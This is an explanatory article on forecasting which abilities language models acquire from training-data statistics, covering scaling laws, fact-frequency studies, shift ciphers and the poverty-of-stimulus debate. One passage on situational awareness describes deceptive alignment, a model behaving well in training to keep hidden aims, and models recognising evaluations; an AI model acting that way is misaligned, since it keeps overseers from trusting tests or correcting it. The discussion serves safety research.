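# Predicting which abilities language models will acquire unasked from the statistics of their training data

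## What it would mean to predict an ability nobody trained for

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous body of text, called a corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. While learning to predict text, the models also pick up abilities that their developers never set out to teach, and some of these matter for safety. Because the corpus exists before the model does, someone could in principle examine it and predict what a model trained on it will be able to do. How well this works in practice varies greatly from one ability to another.

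Naming the author of a text is one such ability. janus, a pseudonymous experimenter with language models, gave GPT-4-base an online forum comment followed by the words "comment by". GPT-4-base is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained only to continue text. The commenter was the essayist Gwern Branwen, who signs as "gwern". The model assigned a probability of about 85% to the continuation "gw", 7% to "G", and less than 1% to each alternative. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tried something similar with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was also trained extensively in other ways. It named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, as she reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

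### How a model learns from text

Language models work on tokens, the pieces into which a fixed procedure cuts a text. A common word is usually one token and a rare name several, so GPT-4-base had to begin with "gw" rather than the whole name. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers run billions or trillions of tokens through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable.

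The score that training tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the text is "good morning" and each word is one token. The model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 as the first word and "morning" a probability of 0.5 after "good". The two losses are −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and −ln 0.5 = 0.69, so the average loss is 1.50 nats. If the model had given "morning" a probability of 0.9, the average would be 1.20. We can also calculate a token's probability from its loss ℓ, as exp(−ℓ). In janus's test, "gw" would have had a loss of only 0.17.

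However, the average loss over a whole corpus is a poor guide to performance on any one task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that losses differ from document to document. When a prompt resembles nothing in the corpus, the loss on its answer also depends on factors besides the training loss, such as model size.

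The simplest way to predict the next token is to count n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. The estimated probability that "morning" follows "good" is the number of times "good morning" occurs divided by the number of times "good" occurs. Counting works well for short runs, but most runs of ten words occur once or never in any corpus, so a table of them is useless for a sentence nobody has written before.

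Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can use all of the preceding text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list twice. The first addition comes from attention, which carries information from one place in the text to another. The layer computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It multiplies the query at the current position by the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. The second addition comes from a small network that processes each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. At the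 word "by" in janus's prompt, the model could therefore use any earlier phrase in the comment.

The corpus does not fully determine what a model learns from it. If every passage signed "Jones" is about birds and has short sentences, a model could associate the name with the subject or with the style, and both rules would fit the corpus equally well. But only the style rule would lead the model to expect short sentences when Jones writes about trains. A model's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such rule over another, and it comes from the design of the network and the training procedure.

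Pretraining produces what developers call a base model, which they train further for most products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen data set, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives a reward for good ones. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. These stages make it harder to trace an ability back to the pretraining corpus. GPT-4-base's ability to name an author must come from text prediction, but later training may have contributed to the same ability in Claude Opus 4.7.

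### Smooth loss, surprising abilities

One thing about language models is easy to predict. As developers increase the data, the size of the model and the computing power together, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. For the amount of data D it has roughly the form

L ≈ A · D^(−α)

where A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in data would cut the loss by about 21%. On a plot with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and it stays straight over several orders of magnitude. The fall cannot go on for ever, because text has some unpredictability of its own that no model can remove.

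Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave an early and influential account of what this regularity leaves out. Their best-known example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, which came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. Nothing in the loss curve marks the place where addition arrives. Any single task is a tiny slice of everything a model predicts, so it can change quickly while the average barely moves; Ganguli and colleagues compare this to daily weather, which is harder to predict than the average for a season. (How much of such a jump is real and how much comes from the way tests score answers is still in dispute.)

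They also worried about abilities that nobody thinks to look for. As an example, they chose a task they consider improper for any language model, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and gave their models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score built for this purpose. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than that of COMPAS. Both the ability and the bias were present before anyone tested for them.

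These examples show that surprises happen, but not that they are unavoidable, since the scaling laws that failed to predict addition are based only on the amount of text and not on its content. Ganguli and colleagues did not test whether a count of the sums in GPT-3's training data would have predicted the ability, and wrote that it was unclear when or why abrupt changes occur.

The contents of the training data may never be enough to predict an ability. Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on one fixed corpus and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-choice examination questions. Every model scored near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The same text can therefore produce a model with or without the ability, depending on how far training has gone. The outcome can also depend on the random numbers that developers assign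 to the weights before training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, because of these starting values, some models of a given size succeed reliably on many tasks while others of the same size fail. Larger models succeed more often. For tasks like these, a prediction made before training can at best give a probability.

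### Competence, performance and propensity

An ability counts here as an unrequested competence if no one chose data, labels or rewards to produce it. The definition depends only on what developers intended, so the corpus may still be full of relevant examples, such as signed web articles for the ability to identify authors.

The word "competence" comes from linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. People who are tired or distracted make mistakes in grammar they know, so a mistake is weak evidence of ignorance. Tests of language models have the same problem, because a wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the ability or only that the prompt failed to bring it out.

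Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Piper came across the difference when she tested Claude on an essay from her own college application. Claude could identify her, but it tended to refuse to identify a student and gave her name only after a more insistent prompt. Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as a propensity, in which an AI tends to use its abilities against what people intend or value, or against their norms. Alignment is the effort to prevent this. Predicting what a model can do is therefore only part of predicting what it will do, although a model cannot misuse an ability it doesn't have.

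Hacking shows why it matters to predict unrequested abilities, and how hard it can be to decide which abilities count as unrequested. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's model tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this, and that the skill followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. But the company plainly did want a better programmer, and finding a flaw to exploit it takes most of the same skills as finding one to repair it. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's account, because they cannot inspect the training data.

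*Language Models Model Us* found that an OpenAI chat model could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays alone. This ability threatens privacy and also makes a model better able to flatter or manipulate the people who use it.

Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, is the ability that bears most directly on alignment. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels. At the first, a system can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and at the third, it understands how its own training and rewards work. At the fourth, it reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future modification or deployment, and at the fifth, it predicts its own behaviour. The top two levels cause the most concern because they make deceptive alignment possible, in which a model behaves well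 during training to keep aims that its developers would otherwise remove. But the second level already makes testing less reliable, because a model's good behaviour in a test it can recognise is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Advance notice would be useful in each of these cases. Developers can only test for abilities they think of, and they could use a forecast from the corpus to decide what to test for, or which documents to leave out before they pay for training.

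### What counts as a forecast

One can forecast whether an ability will appear, when it will appear, or how strong it will be. When it appears depends on the threshold for counting a model as having the ability. If answering 5% of three-digit sums correctly counts as being able to add, GPT-3 acquired addition between 6 and 13 billion weights; if the threshold is 50%, it did so between 13 and 175 billion. Researchers call the point at which performance first passes a stated threshold the emergence point, and a badly chosen threshold can ruin a study. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which tried to predict when models acquire certain abilities during training, at first set the threshold at half of each run's maximum. One outlying measurement late in training made that definition unworkable, so the project switched to fixed thresholds.

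Forecasts differ just as much in what the forecaster gets to look at:

- **The corpus alone.** A corpus-only forecast uses quantities that anyone can measure in the text, such as how often a name occurs, how much the text repeats itself, or how strongly distant words depend on each other. Nobody trains a model or looks inside one.
- **The corpus and the training recipe.** The forecaster also knows the design and size of the model, how many tokens it will process and in what order, and what fine-tuning or reinforcement learning will follow.
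- **Evidence from models.** The forecaster may train smaller models on the same data, test checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training), or take measurements inside a network.

For author identification, a forecaster using only the corpus might count the articles that Piper has signed. Someone with access to models could test a smaller model on her drafts. The second forecast will probably be better, but its success would not show that the count was enough to predict the ability. Evidence from models still has practical advantages. Barez and colleagues describe work that uses smaller models and partly trained versions of the target model to predict whether it will memorise a given passage. A false alarm wastes an inexpensive trial run, whereas a miss means paying to train a full-sized model that leaks the passage.

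The timing of the prediction also matters. Once Claude has named Piper, it is easy to explain the result by the large amount she has published. But the previous version, Opus 4.6, attributed one of the same test passages to a different writer, and her published work can hardly have changed much between the two releases. To make a real forecast, someone would have had to state beforehand which authors the new model would recognise and from how many words, and risk being wrong.

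Much of the existing evidence does not meet that standard. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations of early warning signs inside models are retrospective. Researchers take a finished model, work out the mechanism behind an ability, and then go back through the saved checkpoints to see when the mechanism began to form. Once they know the outcome, they can find some quantity that changed before the ability appeared without much difficulty, but they learn little about how many false alarms the same quantity would have raised in other models.

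*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* uses a stricter procedure. In the open Pythia family of models, an attention component that looks back at the preceding token developed before the models could copy repeated sequences. The paper then fixed its rules, including numerical thresholds for the component and for copying. The copying threshold was an advantage of 2.0 nats on repeated random sequences, or roughly a sevenfold gain in probability. The paper also stated that the idea would be refuted if copying arrived before the component in any family of models. It then applied the rules to two generations of OLMo, models from another laboratory that it had not examined before, and copying did not arrive first in either. The OLMo models had already finished training, so the rules predicted measurements not yet taken rather than the course of a future run. The rules also require looking inside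 a model as it develops, so they cannot help someone who has only the training text.

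## How far counting examples in the data predicts what a model knows

The simplest way to predict what a model will learn from a corpus is to count direct evidence, meaning training examples of the fact or task in question. If ten thousand documents mention both Dante and Florence, a model trained on them will probably name Dante's birthplace correctly, but if only three do, it may well not. These counts predict factual recall well on average, but they predict skills much less well.

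### How researchers count

Researchers can count how often a number or a single word occurs, but facts are harder to count. They usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, birthplace and Florence, and count the documents that contain both the subject and the object. They leave out the relation because a text can express it in many ways, so the count for Dante's birthplace also includes documents about his exile from Florence.

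In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used entity linking, software that works out which person or place a name refers to, to find documents in several corpora that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. They read one such document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting how many documents mention the subject, or how many mention the answer, predicted accuracy less well than counting those that mention both. Neither of these simpler counts correlated with accuracy when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

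The prediction also depends on whether one counts an entity or its name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B's accuracy correlated with the frequency of the exact name in the question, but more strongly with the frequency of the entity it refers to.

Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes of text. Today anyone can look up counts in WIMBD ("What's in My Big Data?"), a searchable index of several open corpora. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted terms in the batches of text that a model processes during training, which shows how often a fact has appeared by any given checkpoint. Their search of 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors.

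Most developers keep their corpora secret, but an open corpus may be a fair substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five separately collected corpora, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Why accuracy follows the logarithm

Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Each tenfold increase in documents therefore added roughly ten percentage points. The first ten points took about 90 more documents, and the last ten took about 9,000.

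Models that work with images show the same pattern. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched five collections of captioned pictures for 4,029 concepts. For each concept, they counted the pictures where it appeared in both the caption and the image. They then tested 34 models, including versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches a picture. Performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time its count grew tenfold.

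A possible explanation comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, who tested 38 language models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

recall ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), with x = a · ln N + b · ln f + c

where N is the number of weights, f is the frequency of the topic, and a, b and c are constants. The idea behind it is that a model stores more concepts than it has separate room for, so they interfere with each other. A frequent concept leaves a stronger signal and a larger model has less noise, and recall succeeds when the signal stands out.

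If we treat recall as a probability, the formula makes the odds of success proportional to frequency f raised to the power b. If b is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in frequency multiplies the odds by ten. This raises a fact's chance of recall from 10% to 53%, but only from 90% to 99% for a fact that is already well known. Plotted against the logarithm of frequency, the curve looks like a straight line in the middle and is flat at the ends.

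Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families, so something else about how each family was made must also matter. The curve fits the signal-and-noise account, but other mechanisms could produce the same shape.

### Are frequent things just easier?

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, an early study of arithmetic, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often whole numbers appear in the Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes. They gave multiplication problems to GPT-J, a model trained on the Pile. After two worked examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth, though even the rare numbers occurred millions of times. Its accuracy was over 20 points higher when multiplying by 24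 than by 23.

But small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so exposure may not explain all of this gap. The study's results on converting decades to years also suggest this. That conversion only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J was nearly perfect at it when given enough examples in the prompt, no matter how common the number was.

Shift ciphers make a cleaner test because they separate how common a task is from how complex it is. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, but it is less common. Tutorials often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide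 spoilers. These were the three most common shifts in C4, a large web corpus, and the only ones at which GPT-4 scored above 3%. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) also used shift ciphers to separate frequency from complexity.

The counts did not predict every result. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 or 3. C4 was a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data, which may have contained more tutorials and fewer forums.

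McCoy and colleagues made a finer comparison using variants of Pig Latin, which differ in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. Of the four variants they counted in the Pile, the most common had 68 examples and the rarest had 8. GPT-4's accuracy at writing each variant rose with its count, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common.

Kandpal and colleagues compared models with people on factual questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models did worst, so those questions were not harder in general. However, the people had a Wikipedia page in front of them, so the comparison concerns reading more than memory. Retraining a model without the relevant documents also lowered its accuracy. Frequency therefore seems to cause much of the difference in accuracy on facts, and the cipher results suggest that it does the same for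 some skills.

Later training can weaken the link between how common a task is in the data and how well a model does it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter task, and a gap in accuracy returned when the researchers made the sorting and decoding tasks harder. A forecast from the pretraining corpus alone would have underestimated o1's accuracy on the rare tasks, though it could still have indicated which ones would need more reasoning.

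### From averages to single facts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked 1,197 facts in 12 languages across checkpoints of OLMo-7B, whose corpus is public. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through training, and 0.93 at the last checkpoint.

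They then tried to predict whether the model would recall each individual fact. For each language, they chose the frequency cut-off that worked best and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. These predictions were right for 84% of facts in Greek, 82% in English and only 60% in Spanish. OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate in English. A correlation of 0.93 across frequency levels can still leave a lot of uncertainty about any one fact.

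A better statistic helps somewhat. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) argues that a model should find NVIDIA's headquarters easier to recall than Apple's, even if the corpus mentions each company with its city equally often, because "Apple" turns up in so many other contexts. The paper therefore uses mutual information, which discounts words that are common everywhere:

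I(s, o) = P(s, o) · log [ P(s, o) / (P(s) · P(o)) ]

Here P(s) is the share of paragraphs that contain the subject, P(o) the share that contain the object, and P(s, o) the share that contain both. Suppose each company appears with its city in one paragraph per million, and each city appears in one per 100,000. If NVIDIA appears in one paragraph per 100,000 and Apple in one per 1,000, the fraction in the brackets is 10,000 for NVIDIA and 100 for Apple, so NVIDIA's mutual information is twice as high.

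The researchers took the logarithm of this quantity and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. To account for model size, they then raised the result to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the number of weights in billions. A fact with a rescaled value of 0.5 scores 0.32 for a model with 1.6 billion weights and 0.47 for one with 13 billion.

The researchers tested three models they had trained and one from elsewhere on 12,468 facts. When they grouped facts with similar values, plain co-occurrence explained 68–75% of the variance in accuracy, and the size-adjusted score explained 84–86%. The improvement was smaller for single facts, where the typical error fell from about 25 percentage points to about 22.

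Computing the score requires only the corpus and the planned size of the model. But to convert the score into a predicted accuracy, the researchers fitted a line to the results of models they had already trained. A developer who wanted to predict a new model's accuracy before training it would have to use a line fitted to earlier models, which might not hold for the new one.

The same count may also predict different performance in different corpora. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small models on rare words, including words that occurred only once in training. Models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had the same count. The rest of the corpus evidently helps a model learn from a few examples. The model's design also mattered most for the rarest words, where counts are least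 informative.

Frequency is related to how a model stores a fact as well as to whether it answers correctly. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns its internal numbers for Miles Davis into a prediction of "trumpet" through many layers of computation. For some relations, a single linear formula gives nearly the same result for every subject (here, every musician). Merullo and colleagues tested such formulas by using them to edit the numbers for one subject so that the model gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar". The edits worked reliably once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. How early in training a model reached that number made no difference.

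These thresholds apply to one way of storing facts, and a model can answer correctly without it. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

The researchers also ran the prediction in reverse, using measurements from OLMo to estimate how often the answers to such questions occurred in GPT-J's corpus. Their estimates were correct to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Outsiders with a model's weights could use this method to learn something about its secret corpus.

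### From single facts to whole tests

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used word frequencies to predict scores on entire benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They measured the mismatch between a corpus and a benchmark as

−Σ Q(w) · log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. This is the cross-entropy loss of a very crude model that knows how common each word is and ignores context.

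All the corpora contained nearly every word in the benchmarks, so simple coverage could not distinguish them, but those words made up a different share of each corpus. The researchers trained models from scratch on three corpora with the same recipe. For their largest models, ranking the corpora by the mismatch gave the correct order on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. A random ranking of three corpora would be correct one time in six, so one success is weak evidence, but eight are hard to dismiss even if the benchmarks resemble each other.

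They next chose documents from one corpus to match the words of seven tests. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the mismatch, and the relationship was almost exactly linear. Scores on four other tests showed no trend. In a second corpus, the gain was only about 8 points per bit. The measure is therefore better for predicting which data will help than for predicting how much they will help.

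It also failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Grammar and arithmetic depend on how words combine, which a list of word frequencies leaves out. Even where it succeeded, familiar vocabulary rather than ability may account for part of the scores, because these tests count the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

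### When the count is zero

Kandpal and colleagues excluded every question for which their software found no relevant documents, because they thought it had probably missed some. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the cases where a model might know something the corpus never states.

Other studies looked at rare and missing combinations. Liu and colleagues found hundreds of facts that OLMo recalled in a language even though they rarely appeared in that language in its training data. Such facts accounted for almost all the errors in Arabic of their rule for predicting recall from frequency. OLMo had mostly learned these facts from English, and they tended to involve names, which carry over easily between languages.

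In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures and captions with combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, although each object occurred separately. CLIP found the picture that matched a caption about as well for these combinations as for familiar ones.

The geometric mean of the separate objects' frequencies also predicted its success. For two objects, this is the square root of the product of their counts. An object seen 100 times and one seen a million times have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects seen 10,000 times each. Because the counts multiply, 900 more pictures of the rare object would help as much as 9 million more of the common one.

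Here the right thing to count was how often each individual object appeared in the data. But Wiedemer and colleagues tested only whether CLIP could recognise several objects at once. They warn that the method may fail when a model must keep track of which object has which property, as in telling a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball.

It is less clear what the parts of reasoning are. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced each response. Their method, influence functions, uses calculus to approximate, without retraining the model, how the probability of a response would change if a document had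 been left out of training.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among them, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, often in code. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line usually helped with others that used different numbers.

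The tasks were easy and the models already did them well, and the sample covered only a small part of the training data. Still, the result means that it is more useful to count documents that demonstrate how to calculate a slope than to search the corpus for the answer to a particular slope problem. The documents that demonstrate the method have no keyword in common. One might explain slopes in words, while another calculates them in a program that never uses the term. Influence functions can find such documents, but they require a trained model.

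The same difficulty affects many of the abilities that matter for safety. Counting the articles that Kelsey Piper has signed is easy, but counting the evidence that teaches a model to recognise a writer by style is much harder, because any signed text might contribute a little. Someone also has to think of an ability before anyone can count the evidence for it. Even the counts that need no keyword start from a list of targets. Kim and colleagues needed the benchmark's words, and Udandarao and colleagues took their concepts from existing tests.

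## What can be learned from input alone, and the argument over child language

Linguists have argued for decades about how young children can form English questions of a kind they have hardly ever heard. Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of how language works, and in 1980 he named this reasoning the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Much of it also applies to any other learner that generalises from a finite amount of text.

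### The argument

To turn a statement into a yes/no question, English speakers move an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is" or "can", to the front. "The boy is smiling" becomes "Is the boy smiling?" A child who hears many simple questions like this one could arrive at either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause.

The rules give the same result when a statement has only one auxiliary, but not for "The boy who is smiling is happy". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", while moving the main one gives the correct "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" The incorrect rule, which linguists call linear, looks simpler because it depends only on word order. The correct rule is hierarchical, meaning it depends on how words group into phrases, so a child who uses it must treat "the boy who is smiling" as a unit.

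Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the general argument in five steps, which come to roughly this:

1. A child hears a finite number of sentences, some of them misleading or ambiguous.
2. Many different grammars fit those sentences.
3. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the correct grammar.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could pick out that grammar from the input.
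5. Children must therefore have built-in constraints, specific to language, that guide them to it.

The usual evidence for the third step is a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama. They had children aged three to five ask a character called Jabba questions, such as whether a boy who was watching Mickey Mouse was happy. None of the children moved the wrong auxiliary. A later study by Ambridge and colleagues did find occasional errors in six- and seven-year-olds, such as "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?"

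The last step of the argument usually gets too little support. *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2010) points out that the argument shows only that a child needs some abstract knowledge to choose the right rule. To conclude that this knowledge is innate, one must also show that the child could not have learned it first.

### Four kinds of evidence

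Positive evidence shows that a sentence belongs to the language, and negative evidence shows that one does not. Either kind can be direct or indirect.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | The child hears "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" | The child hears "I know the boy who is smiling", a sign that the last five words form a unit |
| **Negative** | A parent says that "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" is wrong | The child hears thousands of questions, and none of them has that form |

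Most researchers assume that children get little or no direct negative evidence. This matters most when the wrong grammar allows everything the right one does and more. English speakers can shorten "When do you want to laugh?" to "When do you wanna laugh?", but they cannot shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" in the same way when asking who should do the laughing. A child who thought "wanna" was always possible would never hear a correct sentence that contradicted this belief.

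Even the crucial yes/no questions leave some doubt about the rule. "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" shows that the main auxiliary can move, but a rule that lets any auxiliary move would also allow it.

A pretraining corpus has the same limitation, since it consists mostly of sentences people chose to write and rarely contains sentences labeled as impossible.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can succeed at certain tasks from positive evidence alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) gives a simple version of the proof. A language here is a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from one language, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence of the language appears. After each sentence it guesses the language. It has identified the language if it eventually reaches a correct guess that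 it never changes. To learn a class of languages, a single learner must identify every language in the class from every permitted sequence.

Gold's theorem states that no learner can do this for a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

To see why, let L₁ contain only the sentence "It is cold". L₂ also contains "It is very cold", L₃ adds "It is very very cold", and so on. The infinite language L∞ contains all of these sentences, with any number of "very"s. Suppose that some learner could identify every one of these languages. An adversary could then choose its input as follows:

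1. Repeat "It is cold" until the learner guesses L₁. It must do so eventually, or it would fail to identify L₁.
2. Present the two sentences of L₂ until it guesses L₂.
3. Continue in the same way with L₃, L₄ and all the rest.

If the learner gets stuck at any stage, it has failed to identify a finite language. If it never gets stuck, the adversary eventually presents every sentence of L∞, so the whole sequence is permitted for L∞. But the learner changes its guess infinitely many times, so it fails to identify L∞ too.

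The difficulty comes from how the languages are nested. Without L∞, a learner could succeed by always guessing the smallest language that contains everything it has heard. The complexity of the individual languages isn't the cause, since a class with only one language is trivially learnable, however complicated that language is. Johnson stresses that the proof covers every possible learner, including one that prefers simple grammars or treats the absence of a sentence as a clue.

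Gold's proof is much less informative about children. Gold's learner must cope with every sequence, including one designed to mislead it, but has unlimited time. A child hears ordinary speech and has to learn something close to the local language within a few years (about 4.3 million sentences, by an estimate Johnson cites). A class of languages could be learnable under either set of conditions but not the other. The proof also doesn't show whether any limits on the grammars children consider are innate.

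### What probabilities add

In 1969 James Horning changed the assumption about the input and showed that a learner can identify a grammar, in a probabilistic sense, if the grammar gives each sentence a probability and the learner's sentences are drawn from it at random. Perfors and colleagues place this result in a long line of replies to Gold.

Suppose that speakers of L∞ say "It is cold" half the time, "It is very cold" a quarter of the time, and longer versions the remaining quarter. A learner hears 100 sentences chosen at random, none with more than one "very". If the language were L∞, the probability of this would be (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. The learner can safely rule out L∞ without being told that the longer sentences are wrong. This inference would not be safe in Gold's setting, where an adversary chooses the sentences and can always delay the longer ones further.

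Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) showed that, for a wide class of languages, a learner given only sample sentences can recover the exact process that generates them. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, object that arguments based on the lack of direct negative evidence typically ignore probabilistic learning. The objection is especially relevant to language models, because a model's next-token probabilities must add up to one. Any probability it gives to continuations that never occur therefore raises its loss on those that do.

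Infants also pick up statistics from speech. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of speech made from four three-syllable nonsense words, with no pauses between them. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same syllable, but the last syllable of a word could be followed by any of three. The infants later listened longer to sequences that crossed a word boundary than to the words themselves, so they could tell the two apart. However, finding words in a stream of syllables is much simpler than working out which auxiliary to move.

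### Are the missing sentences really missing?

Chomsky claimed that a person could go through much or all of life without hearing a question that distinguishes the two auxiliary rules. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) searched for such questions. The fifteenth question in their collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles was one: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" They also found examples in speech to a two-year-old called Nina, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

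Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many of these questions a child hears. A child from a poor family might hear 10 million words by the age of three. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of them, or 750,000, are questions. If 1% of the questions are of the crucial kind, the child hears 7,500 of them. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, the child still hears 750, and Pullum and Scholz asked why that would not be enough.

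Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied with a fuller count. They found 14 relevant questions among 20,651 across all 56 of Nina's transcripts, and four among 8,889 in transcripts of speech to another child, Adam. None of the 18 was a yes/no question. At the rate in Nina's transcripts, the child in Pullum and Scholz's calculation would hear about 500 relevant questions by the age of three.

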